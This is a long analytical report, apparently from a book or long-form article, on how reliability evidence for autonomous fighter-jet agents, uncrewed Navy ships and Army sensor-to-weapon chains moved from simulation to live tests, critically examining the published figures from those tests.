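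The rules of the simulated fight matter more than the small sample. US Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, and require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. In the simulation, an aircraft lost only when gunfire used up its health or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, so a collision did not count as a loss. DeMay and colleagues identify aggressive, accurate forward gun attacks as the key to Heron's win over Lockheed, and Banger faced equally accurate gunfire at the merge.

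The agent's tactic may have some merit, since training rules exist to keep pilots alive in peacetime, and an air force at war might welcome a weapon that takes shots its own pilots avoid. But the simulation is poor evidence that those shots would be worth taking, because it left out both the flight of the shells and the danger of a collision.

Banger had formed habits under the training rules. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds, according to Pressman. The score partly measured how quickly a pilot could adapt to an unfamiliar game.

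The headset makes the comparison harder to interpret. It displayed the range, the closing speed and an enlarged outline of the enemy, to match the information the agent had. But Banger had to read the display, while the agent received exact values 50 times a second. On the other hand, Banger was sitting in a room and did not have to endure the 9 G of the simulated turns.

DARPA had asked whether a program could be taught to dogfight, and the Trials showed that it could in simulation. They were not designed to estimate how often such a program would win in real flight. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, said the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

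### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA had planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size jets. It skipped the drones, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). It could do this because the Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, had the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. A safety pilot on board can switch the agent off.

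*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes the build-up to flight from a test pilot's point of view. Teams still had to run their software in simulation, and then with hardware in the loop, before they flew. The preparation involved dozens of organisations and months of detailed planning.

According to *Autonomy for the World* by Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, an agent could fly live only after it had killed its opponent in more than 90% of offensive fights and been shot down in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. The company also checked how smoothly the agent handled the controls and how accurately it used the gun. Kill rates from live fights with the same starting positions would show how much of that performance carried over to real flight, but the Air Force has not released any.

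The first flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 of them, shared between ACE and its own programme for combat beyond visual range. Agents from four developers flew the X-62A in dogfights against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results.

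In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. The crews started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the Air Force's main figures. The table lists them alongside what officials described only in general terms or kept secret.

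| Subject | Specific facts made public | What remains general or secret |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of testing | 21 test flights | How many dogfights they included |
| Software | Over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changed | What the changes fixed |
| Safety | No use of the safety switch during the dogfights; closest approach 2,000 feet | How many fights the crews ended early for other reasons |
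| Combat | None | Who won |
| Match with simulation | One example, from Shield AI | The size of the other differences |

The closest approach came at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the two jets were just over a second from meeting. The safety pilots left the agent in control even that close to another aircraft, which is impressive. But this isn't enough to estimate reliability, because Kohler's statement covers only the dogfights, and the number of dogfights is unknown. A claimed success rate of 87% per flight would assume that all 21 flights went without a takeover. The software also changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the record covers many versions.

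The safety switch is also only one measure of failure. Shield AI lists limits at which the crews would call off a fight, including an altitude below 10,000 feet or a separation of less than 1,000 feet, so a fight could end without anyone touching the switch. The separation limit also excluded part of the simulated gun's range. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the gun did the most damage between 500 and 1,000 feet, so the flights could not test the agents at the distances where the original game had rewarded them most.

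The War Zone, a defence news site, reported that Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, declined to say who won for "national security reasons". That is a legitimate reason to withhold the result, but it leaves outsiders with evidence about control and safety and almost none about fighting skill.

The agents also did not have to find their opponent. Both aircraft carried pods that exchanged their positions and movements over a data link, and the X-62A passed the opponent's data to the agent. Hefron stressed that these data contained noise and were less clean than in a simulation, while Valpiani called them "perfect state data" at the same briefing. They could both be right if the errors were small, but neither man gave a figure. An enemy would not transmit its position. Search notes that the data link supplied fewer than 100 numbers about the opponent, whereas real sensors can produce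 megabits every second that a computer must first interpret.

### What differed between simulation and flight

Valpiani told reporters that the flights differed from simulation in many ways, even with such good data. These differences could come from the aircraft model, data delays, noise, or limits on the controls, but officials have not said how much each contributed.

The clearest public example comes from Shield AI. In early flights, pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed based on its distance from the target, as a human pilot would. Engineers added the limit to the agent's training, and the company says later flights were immediately more precise and safer. Because the company developed the agent and gives no measurements, its account is better evidence of what went wrong than of how well the fix worked.

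The X-62A may also have made the move from simulation easier. During the December 2022 flights, its computers made it imitate an F-16, and an aircraft that follows a programmed model is likely to resemble a simulator's model more closely than an ordinary jet does. Even so, the Air Force Research Laboratory used data from the flights to improve its aircraft models.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes flight tests of a much smaller aircraft, an interceptor drone with a learned controller. The first flights went badly, and the researchers could not tell whether the fault lay in the controller or in the drone's perception of its target. They therefore gave the drone a virtual target, which removed the problem of perception. In six engagements, the drone showed that it could intercept a stationary virtual target, and it then flew eight engagements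 against a moving one. The data link on the X-62A served much the same purpose, because it let testers study how the agent flew before they examined its perception.

The researchers also found that the early flights supplied only 10 to 20 updates a second, although they had trained the controller on 40 to 50. At 10 updates a second, a position can be a tenth of a second old. For two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour, that would be an error of 176 feet.

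Other results are easy to misread. The simulation stopped when the drone reached its target, but in flight the drone continued straight through the virtual target, and in some engagements it then turned hard to find it again. The rudder oscillated heavily in both simulation and flight, so the oscillation isn't evidence of a sim-to-real problem. Approaches from behind the target worked best in simulation. The angle of approach made no clear difference in flight, but that could easily be chance because there were so few engagements.

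### Missiles, infrared sensors and ordinary fighters

Newer tests have replaced more of the simulated parts with real ones. In May and June 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the defence AI company Helsing let Helsing's agent, Centaur, control a Gripen E fighter on three flights to test combat beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the jet and cued the pilot to fire, and on the third flight its opponent was a real Gripen D. The flights showed that an agent could control a production fighter, not just a one-off research aircraft, but three flights are too few to show how often Centaur would succeed.

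The next American trial, Have Remy, was about evading missiles. Lockheed Martin trained agents on billions of simulated missions, and students at the Test Pilot School flew them in the X-62A. According to Aerospace America, the project aimed to prove that agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations could transfer their skills to live flight. The usual argument for randomisation is that an agent that copes with many slightly different simulated aircraft will handle the real one as another variation, so developers do not need to get every detail of the model right as long as reality falls within the range they simulated.

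Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports "robust" transfer in over 100 test points. A test point is a planned flight condition, and flying it does not mean that the agent succeeded. The Aviationist could not tell from the company's announcement whether the flights formed a repeated cycle of testing and retraining or a single sequence. The missiles were presumably simulated, since the jet had students aboard. The flights are therefore better evidence that the agent could perform the manoeuvres than that the manoeuvres would defeat a missile.

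Have Remy also tried out software that monitors whether an agent in flight reproduces its simulated performance. Such a monitor could catch problems that a count of successes would miss, such as an agent completing a manoeuvre while the aircraft responds more slowly than the simulator predicted. It also allows each flight to be compared with simulation, much like a paired run. Before relying on a monitor, a buyer would want to know how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses a real mismatch, but neither figure is public.

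In April 2026 a trial called HAVE HEAT tested part of the perception problem on the X-62A. The aircraft carried an infrared search and track pod, which detects heat from other aircraft without sending out a signal. The agent used the pod's data to intercept a live T-38 training jet, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Chase Kohler, the spokesman for the test wing at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the agent locked onto the targets itself, while people had done this in earlier tests. Kohler's account differs from Hefron's account of the data link, but in both, the earlier agents had help that the HAVE HEAT agent did not.

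Neither Lockheed nor the Air Force has said how many intercepts the agent attempted, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the 27 it completed. If it made 27 attempts, the lower bound on its success rate is about 89%. If it made 40, the bound is about 53%. Both figures assume independent attempts, although several took place on each flight. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Air Force aimed to show that agents could take in live infrared data and direct the jet to a target. The 27 intercepts are enough to establish that.

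An intercept is also easier than a dogfight. The agent had to fly into a tactical position near the T-38, and neither organisation has said how hard the T-38 tried to get away. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* contrasts the trial with the earlier dogfights, in which the opponent shared its data throughout. The agent had no such data in HAVE HEAT, but the Air Force has not yet announced a close dogfight in which an agent relied only on its own sensors.

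The work has also spread beyond the X-62A. In July, DARPA (2026) announced flights of an AI-controlled F-16 from the VENOM programme at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The Air Force is modifying six F-16s for the programme. The modifications let a pilot on board switch between human and AI control, and leave the aircraft's core software unchanged. Flying several aircraft will let testers learn whether an agent works on more than one airframe, which they cannot learn from the X-62A alone.

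DARPA will use the VENOM jets in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which concerns fights between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. By September 2026, mock dogfights under AI control had become routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. AIR is harder because agents will have incomplete information and will have to coordinate with other aircraft. Valpiani, who managed AIR until July, said that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war.

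Research on this kind of combat still depends heavily on simulation. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained pairs of simulated F-16s to fight other pairs beyond visual range. Brazilian fighter pilots watched recordings and recognised tactics from their own training, such as mutual support. But the aircraft stayed at a constant altitude and the opponents never adapted, so the agents may have learned to beat one predictable enemy. The researchers acknowledge both limits and name hardware-in-the-loop testing as the next step.

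### Which discoveries needed flight

Several lessons from these programmes did not require an aircraft. A simulator with realistic shells and a penalty for collisions would have shown how much of Heron's advantage came from the rules. Shield AI's pilots might have noticed the over-aggressive approaches in a simulator cockpit, although they may have judged them differently when the other jet was real. The interceptor's researchers could have found the hard turn by letting the simulation continue past the target, and the slow updates by testing the radio link on the ground.

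Developers can also use simulators to measure how much a program relies on information it may lose, which tells them before the first flight which sensor failures to worry about. Dantas and colleagues trained networks to copy a pilot's commands from 30 simulated attacks on a ground target. With full information, their best network accounted for 97% of the variation in the commands. When they removed speeds, accelerations and other values that instruments do not report directly, this share fell to 67%. For a simpler network, it fell from 73% to 32%.

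Engineers needed flight tests to find values that nobody knew beforehand, such as how the real jet differed from its model and how much noise the data link added. They can then put these values into the simulator. Lockheed did something similar in Have Remy, when it recreated the agent's in-flight behaviour in simulation and tested changes there within hours.

Researchers also need real aircraft to study how people react to danger, because a pilot in a simulator can leave the AI agent in control without risking anything. As part of ACE, Air Force test pilots flew L-29 training jets with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses, so researchers could look for signs of trust in the AI.

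Infrared sensors also need flight tests because, according to *Search*, they can lose a target that contrasts too little with the sky. Engineers can simulate such losses, but they need real flights to learn how often they happen and in what conditions. HAVE HEAT began to provide that evidence with eight flights against one type of target, all in one month over the Californian desert.

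## Uncrewed ships: engine stands, simulated traffic and months at sea

The US Navy has released figures on what went wrong aboard its uncrewed ships, whereas the Air Force kept the results of its dogfights secret. An uncrewed ship has to run for weeks with nobody aboard to change a filter and keep clear of other traffic. Contractors tested on land whether engines could run unattended for that long. To test how well the ships handled traffic, the Navy sent four prototypes around the Pacific for five months and counted how often they performed badly near other vessels and how often people had to step in.

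### Thirty days without a mechanic

In the defence act for fiscal 2021, Congress barred the Navy from starting formal development of its Large Unmanned Surface Vessel until engines for it had run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without human help. The Navy wanted the ship, which was to be more than 200 feet long, to carry extra missiles for the fleet.

To pass, an engine had to run without any failure or issue that would need maintenance of any kind during 30 days on an uncrewed ship (U.S. Navy, 2024). Bollinger and Carter Machinery were the first to pass, in December 2023, with a 1,550-kilowatt Caterpillar engine that they ran on land in Chesapeake, Virginia, after 100 hours of preliminary testing (U.S. Navy, 2023). Four teams had passed by March 2024 (U.S. Navy, 2024), and two more passed later. The sixth team tested its engine in Tooele, Utah, between June 19 and September 5, 2024 (U.S. Navy,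 2024).

Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, who ran the office responsible, said the Navy had demonstrated a power system that could work for 30 days without maintenance. Each engine had completed one such run. By the zero-failure formula, 720 hours without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the mean time between failures is at least about 240 hours. An engine with a mean of 240 hours would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing a second 30-day run. To claim a 90% chance of completing 30 days with the same confidence, the Navy would need 29 failure-free runs of the same model, which would take more than two years on a single test stand.

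The teams tested different models from Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU, so the higher figure of about 1,440 hours from pooling the six passes does not describe any particular ship. Diesels of these families already power many crewed vessels, which gave the Navy another reason for confidence. That record is probably better evidence about the engines than the test was. The test mainly added a check that a month without servicing does not quickly cause problems.

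It is also unclear how long the engines ran. *Do You Believe?* (ComNavOps, 2024), from a blog critical of the Navy, quotes the programme manager, Captain Scot Searles, on the test engine: "It can start and stop, but nobody can touch it." The blogger's conclusion that a contractor had failed and the Navy had relaxed the rule is a guess. A ship's engines may well stop and start in normal service, but if an engine ran for only half of the 720 hours, the test would support a mean of 120 running hours, not 240.

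A similar question applies to the Utah dates, which span 78 days, long enough for two and a half 30-day runs. The team may have spent the extra weeks on preparation, or it may have had to start again. Restarting would matter because an engine with a 5% chance of passing on one attempt has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three.

The Navy's list names only engines that passed. Marine Link's *FMD's New High-speed Engine to be Tested for US Navy’s LUSV Platform* (2023) reported that Fairbanks Morse Defense had a contract to run its engine through the same 720-hour test, starting that summer or autumn. That engine is not among the six listed. It may have failed, or the company may have withdrawn or never started the test. Without the number of attempts, an outsider cannot calculate a pass rate.

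In December 2025, President Trump signed a law that repeals the 2021 provision and requires the contract for each new class of medium or large uncrewed ship to include the 720-hour demonstration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2025). The builder can do the test on land or at sea, with equipment that matches what the ship will carry. Until the Navy certifies a pass, it cannot accept delivery and must withhold part of the financing.

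Tying the test to the equipment a ship will carry is an improvement, but the law still requires only one run. The demonstration must cover "any of" two systems, propulsion and electrical power, which seems to let a builder test just one. The law sets no comparable test for the software that steers the ship. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the fiscal 2027 act has a section headed "Operational Autonomy Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels", so Congress may address that software next.

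### Testing the rules of the road in simulation

Ships avoid one another by following the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard. When their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other normally holds its course and speed. The ship giving way should act early and turn far enough for the other crew to notice. The rules also require good seamanship, which is harder to program.

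Testers can stage thousands of near-collisions in simulation without risking a ship. They place other vessels at chosen positions, courses and speeds, let the software steer, and measure the closest point of approach, the smallest distance between the two ships. Before either ship turns, the software can predict when that point will come. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the time remaining is

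t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance at that moment is |**r** + **v**t|. Suppose an uncrewed ship is heading north at 15 knots. Another ship, 4 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north, is heading west at 15 knots. The formula gives 16 minutes and a distance of zero, so they will collide unless one of them acts. The other ship is to starboard, so the uncrewed ship must give way. A tester can check whether it turned, how early, whether it passed behind the other ship and how much room it left.

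The prediction is only as accurate as its inputs. If the radar plot puts the other ship's course 5 degrees too far north, the same formula gives a passing distance of about a quarter of a nautical mile instead of a collision. A simulation that supplies exact positions, as the AlphaDogfight arena did, tests whether the software follows the rules but not whether the ship's sensors can locate other vessels accurately.

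The Navy's public figures from the Pacific include no paired runs, so outsiders cannot tell how well simulation would have predicted what happened there.

### The Integrated Battle Problems

The Pacific Fleet tests uncrewed systems together in exercises called Integrated Battle Problems. The first ran from April 19 to 26, 2021, with 29 uncrewed systems, about half of them surface craft. Janes' *US Navy puts unmanned integration to the test* describes the exercise's purpose as demonstrating what closer integration of crewed and uncrewed forces could offer, which would make it more a demonstration than a test.

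Battle Problem 23.1 followed off southern California in the spring of 2023. More than 20 organisations took part, and one experiment launched a drone aircraft from the deck of an uncrewed ship. Commander Jeremiah Daley, who led the Navy's uncrewed ship division, told USNI News that the aim was to see how platforms from several companies performed and worked together. The fleet held another Battle Problem in 2024.

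Battle Problem 23.2 is the most useful of the series for judging reliability, largely because it lasted five months, during which the ships met weather and traffic that the organisers had not arranged. It ran from August 7, 2023, to January 15, 2024. Four prototypes, Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Mariner and Ranger, covered a combined 46,651 nautical miles and visited Japan and Australia, according to the U.S. Navy's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024). They also worked with Japanese and Australian forces and an American carrier group.

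All four uncrewed ships had people aboard at times. DefenseScoop's *Navy’s robo-ship quartet completes 5-month exercise sailing the Pacific* (2024) reports that Sea Hunter and Seahawk, which have no toilets or running water, carried people only when entering and leaving port, while the larger Mariner and Ranger sailed home with a small crew. Daley's team also experimented with controlling the ships from shore and from other warships, and with handing control from one place to another.

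### 183 encounters with other ships

Searles presented the results at a naval conference in January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing ‘inappropriate’ interactions at sea*. The four ships had 183 encounters in which the collision rules applied. The software handled more than 80% of them exactly as expected. About half of the rest were "questionable", meaning that the ship obeyed the rules but acted unexpectedly. The Navy judged 14 to be inappropriate. If 14 were also questionable, about 155 encounters, or 85%, went as expected.

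Fourteen of the 183 encounters is 7.7%. Treating the encounters as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 12.4%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the encounters came from only four ships, and a badly placed antenna on one ship affects every encounter that ship has. If the correlation among each ship's encounters were only 0.05, the 183 encounters would give about as much information as 56 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 18%.

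Searles's examples suggest several causes. In one encounter, the ship's structure blocked its antenna in one direction. The ship's supervisor tracked another vessel into this blind spot and thought the ship reacted too slowly when the vessel came out.

Weather caused other problems. Heavy rain could make a wave or a rain cloud look like a solid object, and the ship would manoeuvre to avoid it. In another case, rough seas led a ship to prefer a particular heading, on which its sensors reported more and more false contacts. Each contact prompted another avoidance manoeuvre. Given the sensor data, the steering software may have followed the rules perfectly throughout. The ships also had difficulty matching camera images to radar detections.

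Searles also included cases in which a ship struggled to return to an assigned area or to its position relative to another ship. These control problems do not necessarily break traffic rules, so the 7.7% is not purely a rate of dangerous encounters. The Navy has not published the criteria its judges used.

The questionable encounters count as successes if the Navy claims only that the ships obey the collision rules, but some count as failures if it claims that crewed ships can safely sail beside the uncrewed ones, because crews plan their movements around what they expect other ships to do. Searles compared these encounters to a driverless car braking hard on a highway for something only it has detected. Counting both groups as failures would roughly double the rate, to about 15%.

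None of this shows whether the software is worse than a human watch officer, who also makes poor decisions. Finding out would require the same judges to score crewed ships in similar traffic, preferably without knowing which ships had crews.

The 7.7% figure is also little evidence of how the software would perform alone in a crowded strait. The ships averaged one rule-governed encounter every 255 nautical miles, which suggests mostly open water. Sea Hunter and Seahawk took people aboard for the approaches to port, where traffic is usually heaviest. The Congressional Research Service notes that draft requirements for the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel also called for several sailors aboard in such places because of the software's limits.

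### Counting 157 interventions

People intervened 157 times during Battle Problem 23.2. Searles set aside 109 interventions as unrelated to autonomy. Some were "matters of human convenience", and others were faults in communications and control systems that someone had to go aboard to fix. That left 48 "interventions of concern": 17 for sensing and perception, 9 for manoeuvring decisions, 11 for the hull, machinery and electrical systems, and 11 for weather and other causes.

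According to Searles, the 48 interventions amounted to about one every 42 hours, and he was not satisfied with a ship that needed a human every two days. Multiplying 48 by 42 gives about 2,016 hours of operation, so all 157 interventions would come to about one every 13 hours.

But 2,016 hours seems too low for the distance. To cover 46,651 nautical miles in that time, the ships would have needed to average 23 knots, which is very fast for a long ocean passage. Leidos, whose software runs Sea Hunter and Seahawk, reports lifetime totals for its systems that imply an average of about 14 knots. At that speed, the distance would take about 3,270 hours. Perhaps the Navy counted only the hours when the software was fully in charge, or only part of the deployment. The table shows how much the choice of hours changes the result.

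| Interventions counted | Number | Hours between them if the ships ran for 2,016 hours | Hours between them if the ships ran for 3,270 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 157 | 13 | 21 |
| "Of concern" | 48 | 42 | 68 |
| Perception and manoeuvring | 26 | 78 | 126 |
| Hull, machinery and electrical | 11 | 183 | 297 |

The Navy's other headline figure does not quite match either total. Searles said that people had to deal with perception and autonomy problems about once every four days. His counts give one intervention every 3.2 days over 2,016 hours, or one every 5.2 days over 3,270 hours. The difference is small, and loose rounding or a slightly different classification could explain it, but a buyer needs to know which hours and interventions went into the four-day figure to tell whether the next exercise shows an improvement.

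The average time between interventions depends more on which interventions are counted than on chance. With 48 independent interventions in 2,016 hours, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 32 to 57 hours. Including the 109 excluded interventions reduces the average by more than a factor of three.

The Navy can reasonably leave out matters of convenience if it means to measure the autonomy software. If it means to measure the ship, leaving out the communications faults is harder to defend, because a ship that needs a technician to come aboard in mid-ocean is no longer uncrewed. Such faults matter more under the same December 2025 act, which bars the Navy from contracting to build the first batch of its newest class until it certifies that the ships will have no support systems for a crew. With nowhere for people to live aboard, any fault that needs someone on the spot will mean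 sending another ship. The Navy has not said how many of the 109 were faults of this kind.

A crew's presence can also raise the count. Someone uneasy on Ranger's bridge can take the wheel at once, perhaps in a situation the software would have handled. On Sea Hunter, the same unease would more likely lead to a radio command or no action. Results for each ship would help, but the Navy released only totals.

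At sea, the prototypes averaged one hull, machinery or electrical intervention every 183 hours. At that rate, a ship has about a 2% chance of running for 720 hours, the length of the engine tests, without one. Using the longer estimate of running time, the chance is about 9%. This doesn't contradict the engines' passes on land, because the prototypes did not use the engines that passed, and the intervention count also covers problems with pumps, wiring, steering gear and the hull.

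### Drone boats off California in 2025

The Navy was also buying much smaller craft, more like speedboats than ships. In July 2025 it tested several off California. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained video of the collision and reported that rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the boats by their appearance, the stalled one as Saronic's Corsair and the other as BlackSea's GARC.

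Weeks earlier, on June 23, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain went into the water but declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive attributes the acceleration to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and other companies' autonomy software. This explanation fits the account of the mistaken command. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of such software. L3Harris would not discuss the contract, but an executive said the company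 "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

The two incidents show that an earlier success had established little about the boats' reliability. In April 2025 the Navy office buying the boats had announced a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's craft and called it "a major step forward". By August BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs, so any shared software fault would have affected a whole fleet. Nobody has published the number of runs, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often the boats fail.

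Saronic's design stayed in favour. The acquisition newsletter *Headlines* has since listed reports that American forces used Corsairs to attack Iran. A first use in combat shows commanders were willing to rely on the boat, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

### Results from 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, released *Robotic Autonomous Systems* in June 2026. It is the public version of a secret report from March 2025, so its findings predate the collision. GAO interviewed more than 200 officials and blamed slow progress mostly on changing leadership and on a system designed for buying conventional ships. The Navy had fixed the requirements for its large uncrewed ship at the start instead of revising them as it learned from prototypes.

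GAO thought that more experimentation was helping the Navy work out how to use such vessels and what to ask for. The public version gives no failure rates, though, and earlier GAO work suggests why good ones are scarce. In 2022 GAO found that the Navy had not yet set criteria for evaluating its prototypes. Two years later, after Battle Problem 23.2 had ended, fleet officials were still planning how to assess them. If nobody sets a limit beforehand, it is hard to decide what to do about a count of 14 inappropriate encounters. Officials had also struggled to collect data because suppliers owned the software and its interfaces.

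GAO recommended organising the work as a single portfolio, developing systems in steps and defining who is responsible for what. It still lists all three recommendations as open, although the Navy put its robotic systems under one acquisition executive later in 2025.

By then the Navy had merged its large and medium ship programmes. In the summer of 2026 it tried a different way of buying, and seven companies began sea trials of their own vessels. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026), a commentary by Josh Richards, gives the requirement as 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderate waves of up to about eight feet, carrying up to 25 metric tons of cargo. The trials are due to end this month. Each company that completes them will receive $15 million and become eligible for production orders. In October a court told the Navy to reconsider its decision to exclude Saildrone, another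 contender, but did not require it to delay the trials.

A voyage of that length at that speed takes 100 hours. Completing it without a failure would support a mean time between failures of about 33 hours. A ship that needed an intervention every 42 hours, as the prototypes did on the Navy's count in 2023, would have only a 9% chance of finishing without one. Completing the voyage would therefore be difficult for such a ship, but it would still be weak evidence of reliability. The result will also depend on whether the Navy lets a company restart after a breakdown and whether it counts a remote correction as a failure.

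Richards also points out that a long voyage shows that the engineering works, but commanders learn how to use a vessel, and whether they asked for the right one, by operating it repeatedly alongside destroyers, supply ships and Marines. The Navy needs to record operating hours and faults in both kinds of trial, and in work with the fleet it also needs to record what other crews had to do differently because the uncrewed ship was there.

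The older prototypes had moved further into fleet use by then. Sea Hunter was the only medium uncrewed ship at RIMPAC 2026, a large multinational exercise centred on Hawaii, and it travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles under its own control from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. Seahawk became the first such vessel to deploy operationally with a carrier strike group, the USS *Theodore Roosevelt*'s. Both accounts come from a Leidos press release carried by Seapower Magazine, *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026). The company says that Seahawk can comply with the collision rules and navigate without GPS, but doesn't say how many encounters or interventions there were.

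Leidos reports 14,000 hours of "safe autonomous operation" across its vessels. This is a respectable record if "safe" means that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, but that definition allows a great deal of human help. At the Navy's 2023 rate, 14,000 hours would include more than 330 interventions of concern. Like Waymo's mileage, the total also combines many versions of the software, spanning more than a decade.

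The deployment puts Seahawk in close to real working conditions, with a strike group's communications and schedule. It could supply the figures that 23.2 lacked if the Navy records hours under software control and logs the cause of every intervention. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, notes that key questions remain about how the Navy will use its uncrewed boats, even as it invests heavily in them. Until the Navy answers them, nobody can define the operational profile needed to judge Seahawk's record.

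### Faults that could have surfaced on land

The Navy could have found the blind spot without going to sea. Engineers could have worked out the blocked arc from the ship's drawings, or watched the radar while a small boat circled the ship in harbour. If they had then removed that arc from the simulated sensor's view, ordinary crossing encounters would have shown the software losing track of a vessel and reacting late when it reappeared.

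A technician could have reproduced the runaway boat under tow in a bench test by tying the boat down, setting it up for towing and sending it an engine command. The July collision is simple to simulate by having one boat stop dead in another's path. To reproduce the communication faults, though, testers would have had to connect the boat's real computer to the outside company's software and then delay or drop messages between them. A simulator in which every message arrives would have missed those faults. Simulation would also have been a poor guide to what the operators did while trying to restart a stalled boat with another one under way nearby.

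A simulation with realistic waves and steering delays might have shown that ships would struggle to get back into position. The chain of false contacts in rough seas was harder to foresee because it involved both steering and sensing, which engineers often test separately. The waves influenced the choice of heading, and the heading made the sensors perform worse. A ship would have passed a steering test with perfect sensors, and it might also have passed a sensor test on a steady platform.

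To test in the laboratory how a ship's software handles rain, engineers first need data from the sea. Once a ship has recorded its radar and camera data in a squall, they can replay the recording to each new version of the software. But they cannot learn from the recordings how often such squalls will occur on the routes the Navy cares about.

To find manoeuvres that were lawful but surprising, the Navy could have put experienced mariners in a ship-bridge simulator, had them meet the software in traffic and asked them to predict its next move. That would have been cheap and would probably have caught the most obvious cases, but it would have been less informative about a tired officer on a real bridge at night, who has other ships to watch and may not know that the one ahead has nobody aboard.

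## Project Convergence: what Army experiments from 2020 to 2026 found

An anonymous source blamed the drone-boat incidents off California partly on poor communication between the boats and other companies' software. The US Army faces the same problem on a larger scale when it links sensors, computers and weapons that different suppliers built for different purposes. Since 2020 it has tested such links in Project Convergence, a series of large experiments held mostly in the deserts of the American Southwest. The Army has published few measurements from these experiments, so outsiders can learn more about how the links failed than about how often they failed.

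### From sensor to weapon

To hit a distant target, soldiers have to find it, recognise it, report it, choose a weapon, pass on the order and fire. People have traditionally done much of this by hand, sometimes reading information from one screen and typing it into another system. The Army wanted its computers to pass the information directly.

Defense One's *Inside the Army's Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* describes one such chain from the first experiment, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in September 2020. Satellites detected missile launchers and sent the information to a ground station in Washington state, more than a thousand miles from Yuma. An operator there sent the target data to Yuma, where a fire command went to a prototype cannon with a range of 70 kilometres. In other scenarios, drones and helicopters searched for targets, and software picked out vehicles in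 their camera images. Small drones relayed the data through a mesh network, in which each radio passes on messages for the others.

A program called FIRESTORM combined the sensor reports into a map of friendly and enemy forces and recommended which weapon should hit which target. The recommendation appeared on an operator's screen, often almost instantly, according to C4ISRNET, and the operator reviewed and approved it.

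### Why a chain fails more often than its links

Suppose the chain has six links. A sensor detects the target, software recognises it, a network carries the report, FIRESTORM recommends a weapon, the network carries the order, and the weapon destroys the target. If each link works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works

0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

or 74% of the time. For the chain to reach 95%, each link would have to work about 99.1% of the time.

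Failures may not be independent. The chain works 95% of the time if all six links fail on the same occasions, perhaps because they share a power supply, but only 70% of the time if no two links ever fail together. If operators can repeat any failed step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, each link works 99.75% of the time and the chain 98.5%. But repeats take time, and resending a message does not help while a hill still blocks the radio.

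All these figures hold only if each link works as well in the chain as it did alone. A link often works less well in the chain because it depends on what the previous one supplies. An engineer testing FIRESTORM on a bench can give it a target report in the right format with an exact position, but in the field the report may arrive late or in a format the program cannot read. A truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour moves 500 metres in a minute, so if the report is a minute old, the gun will miss even though it and the sensor both passed their own tests.

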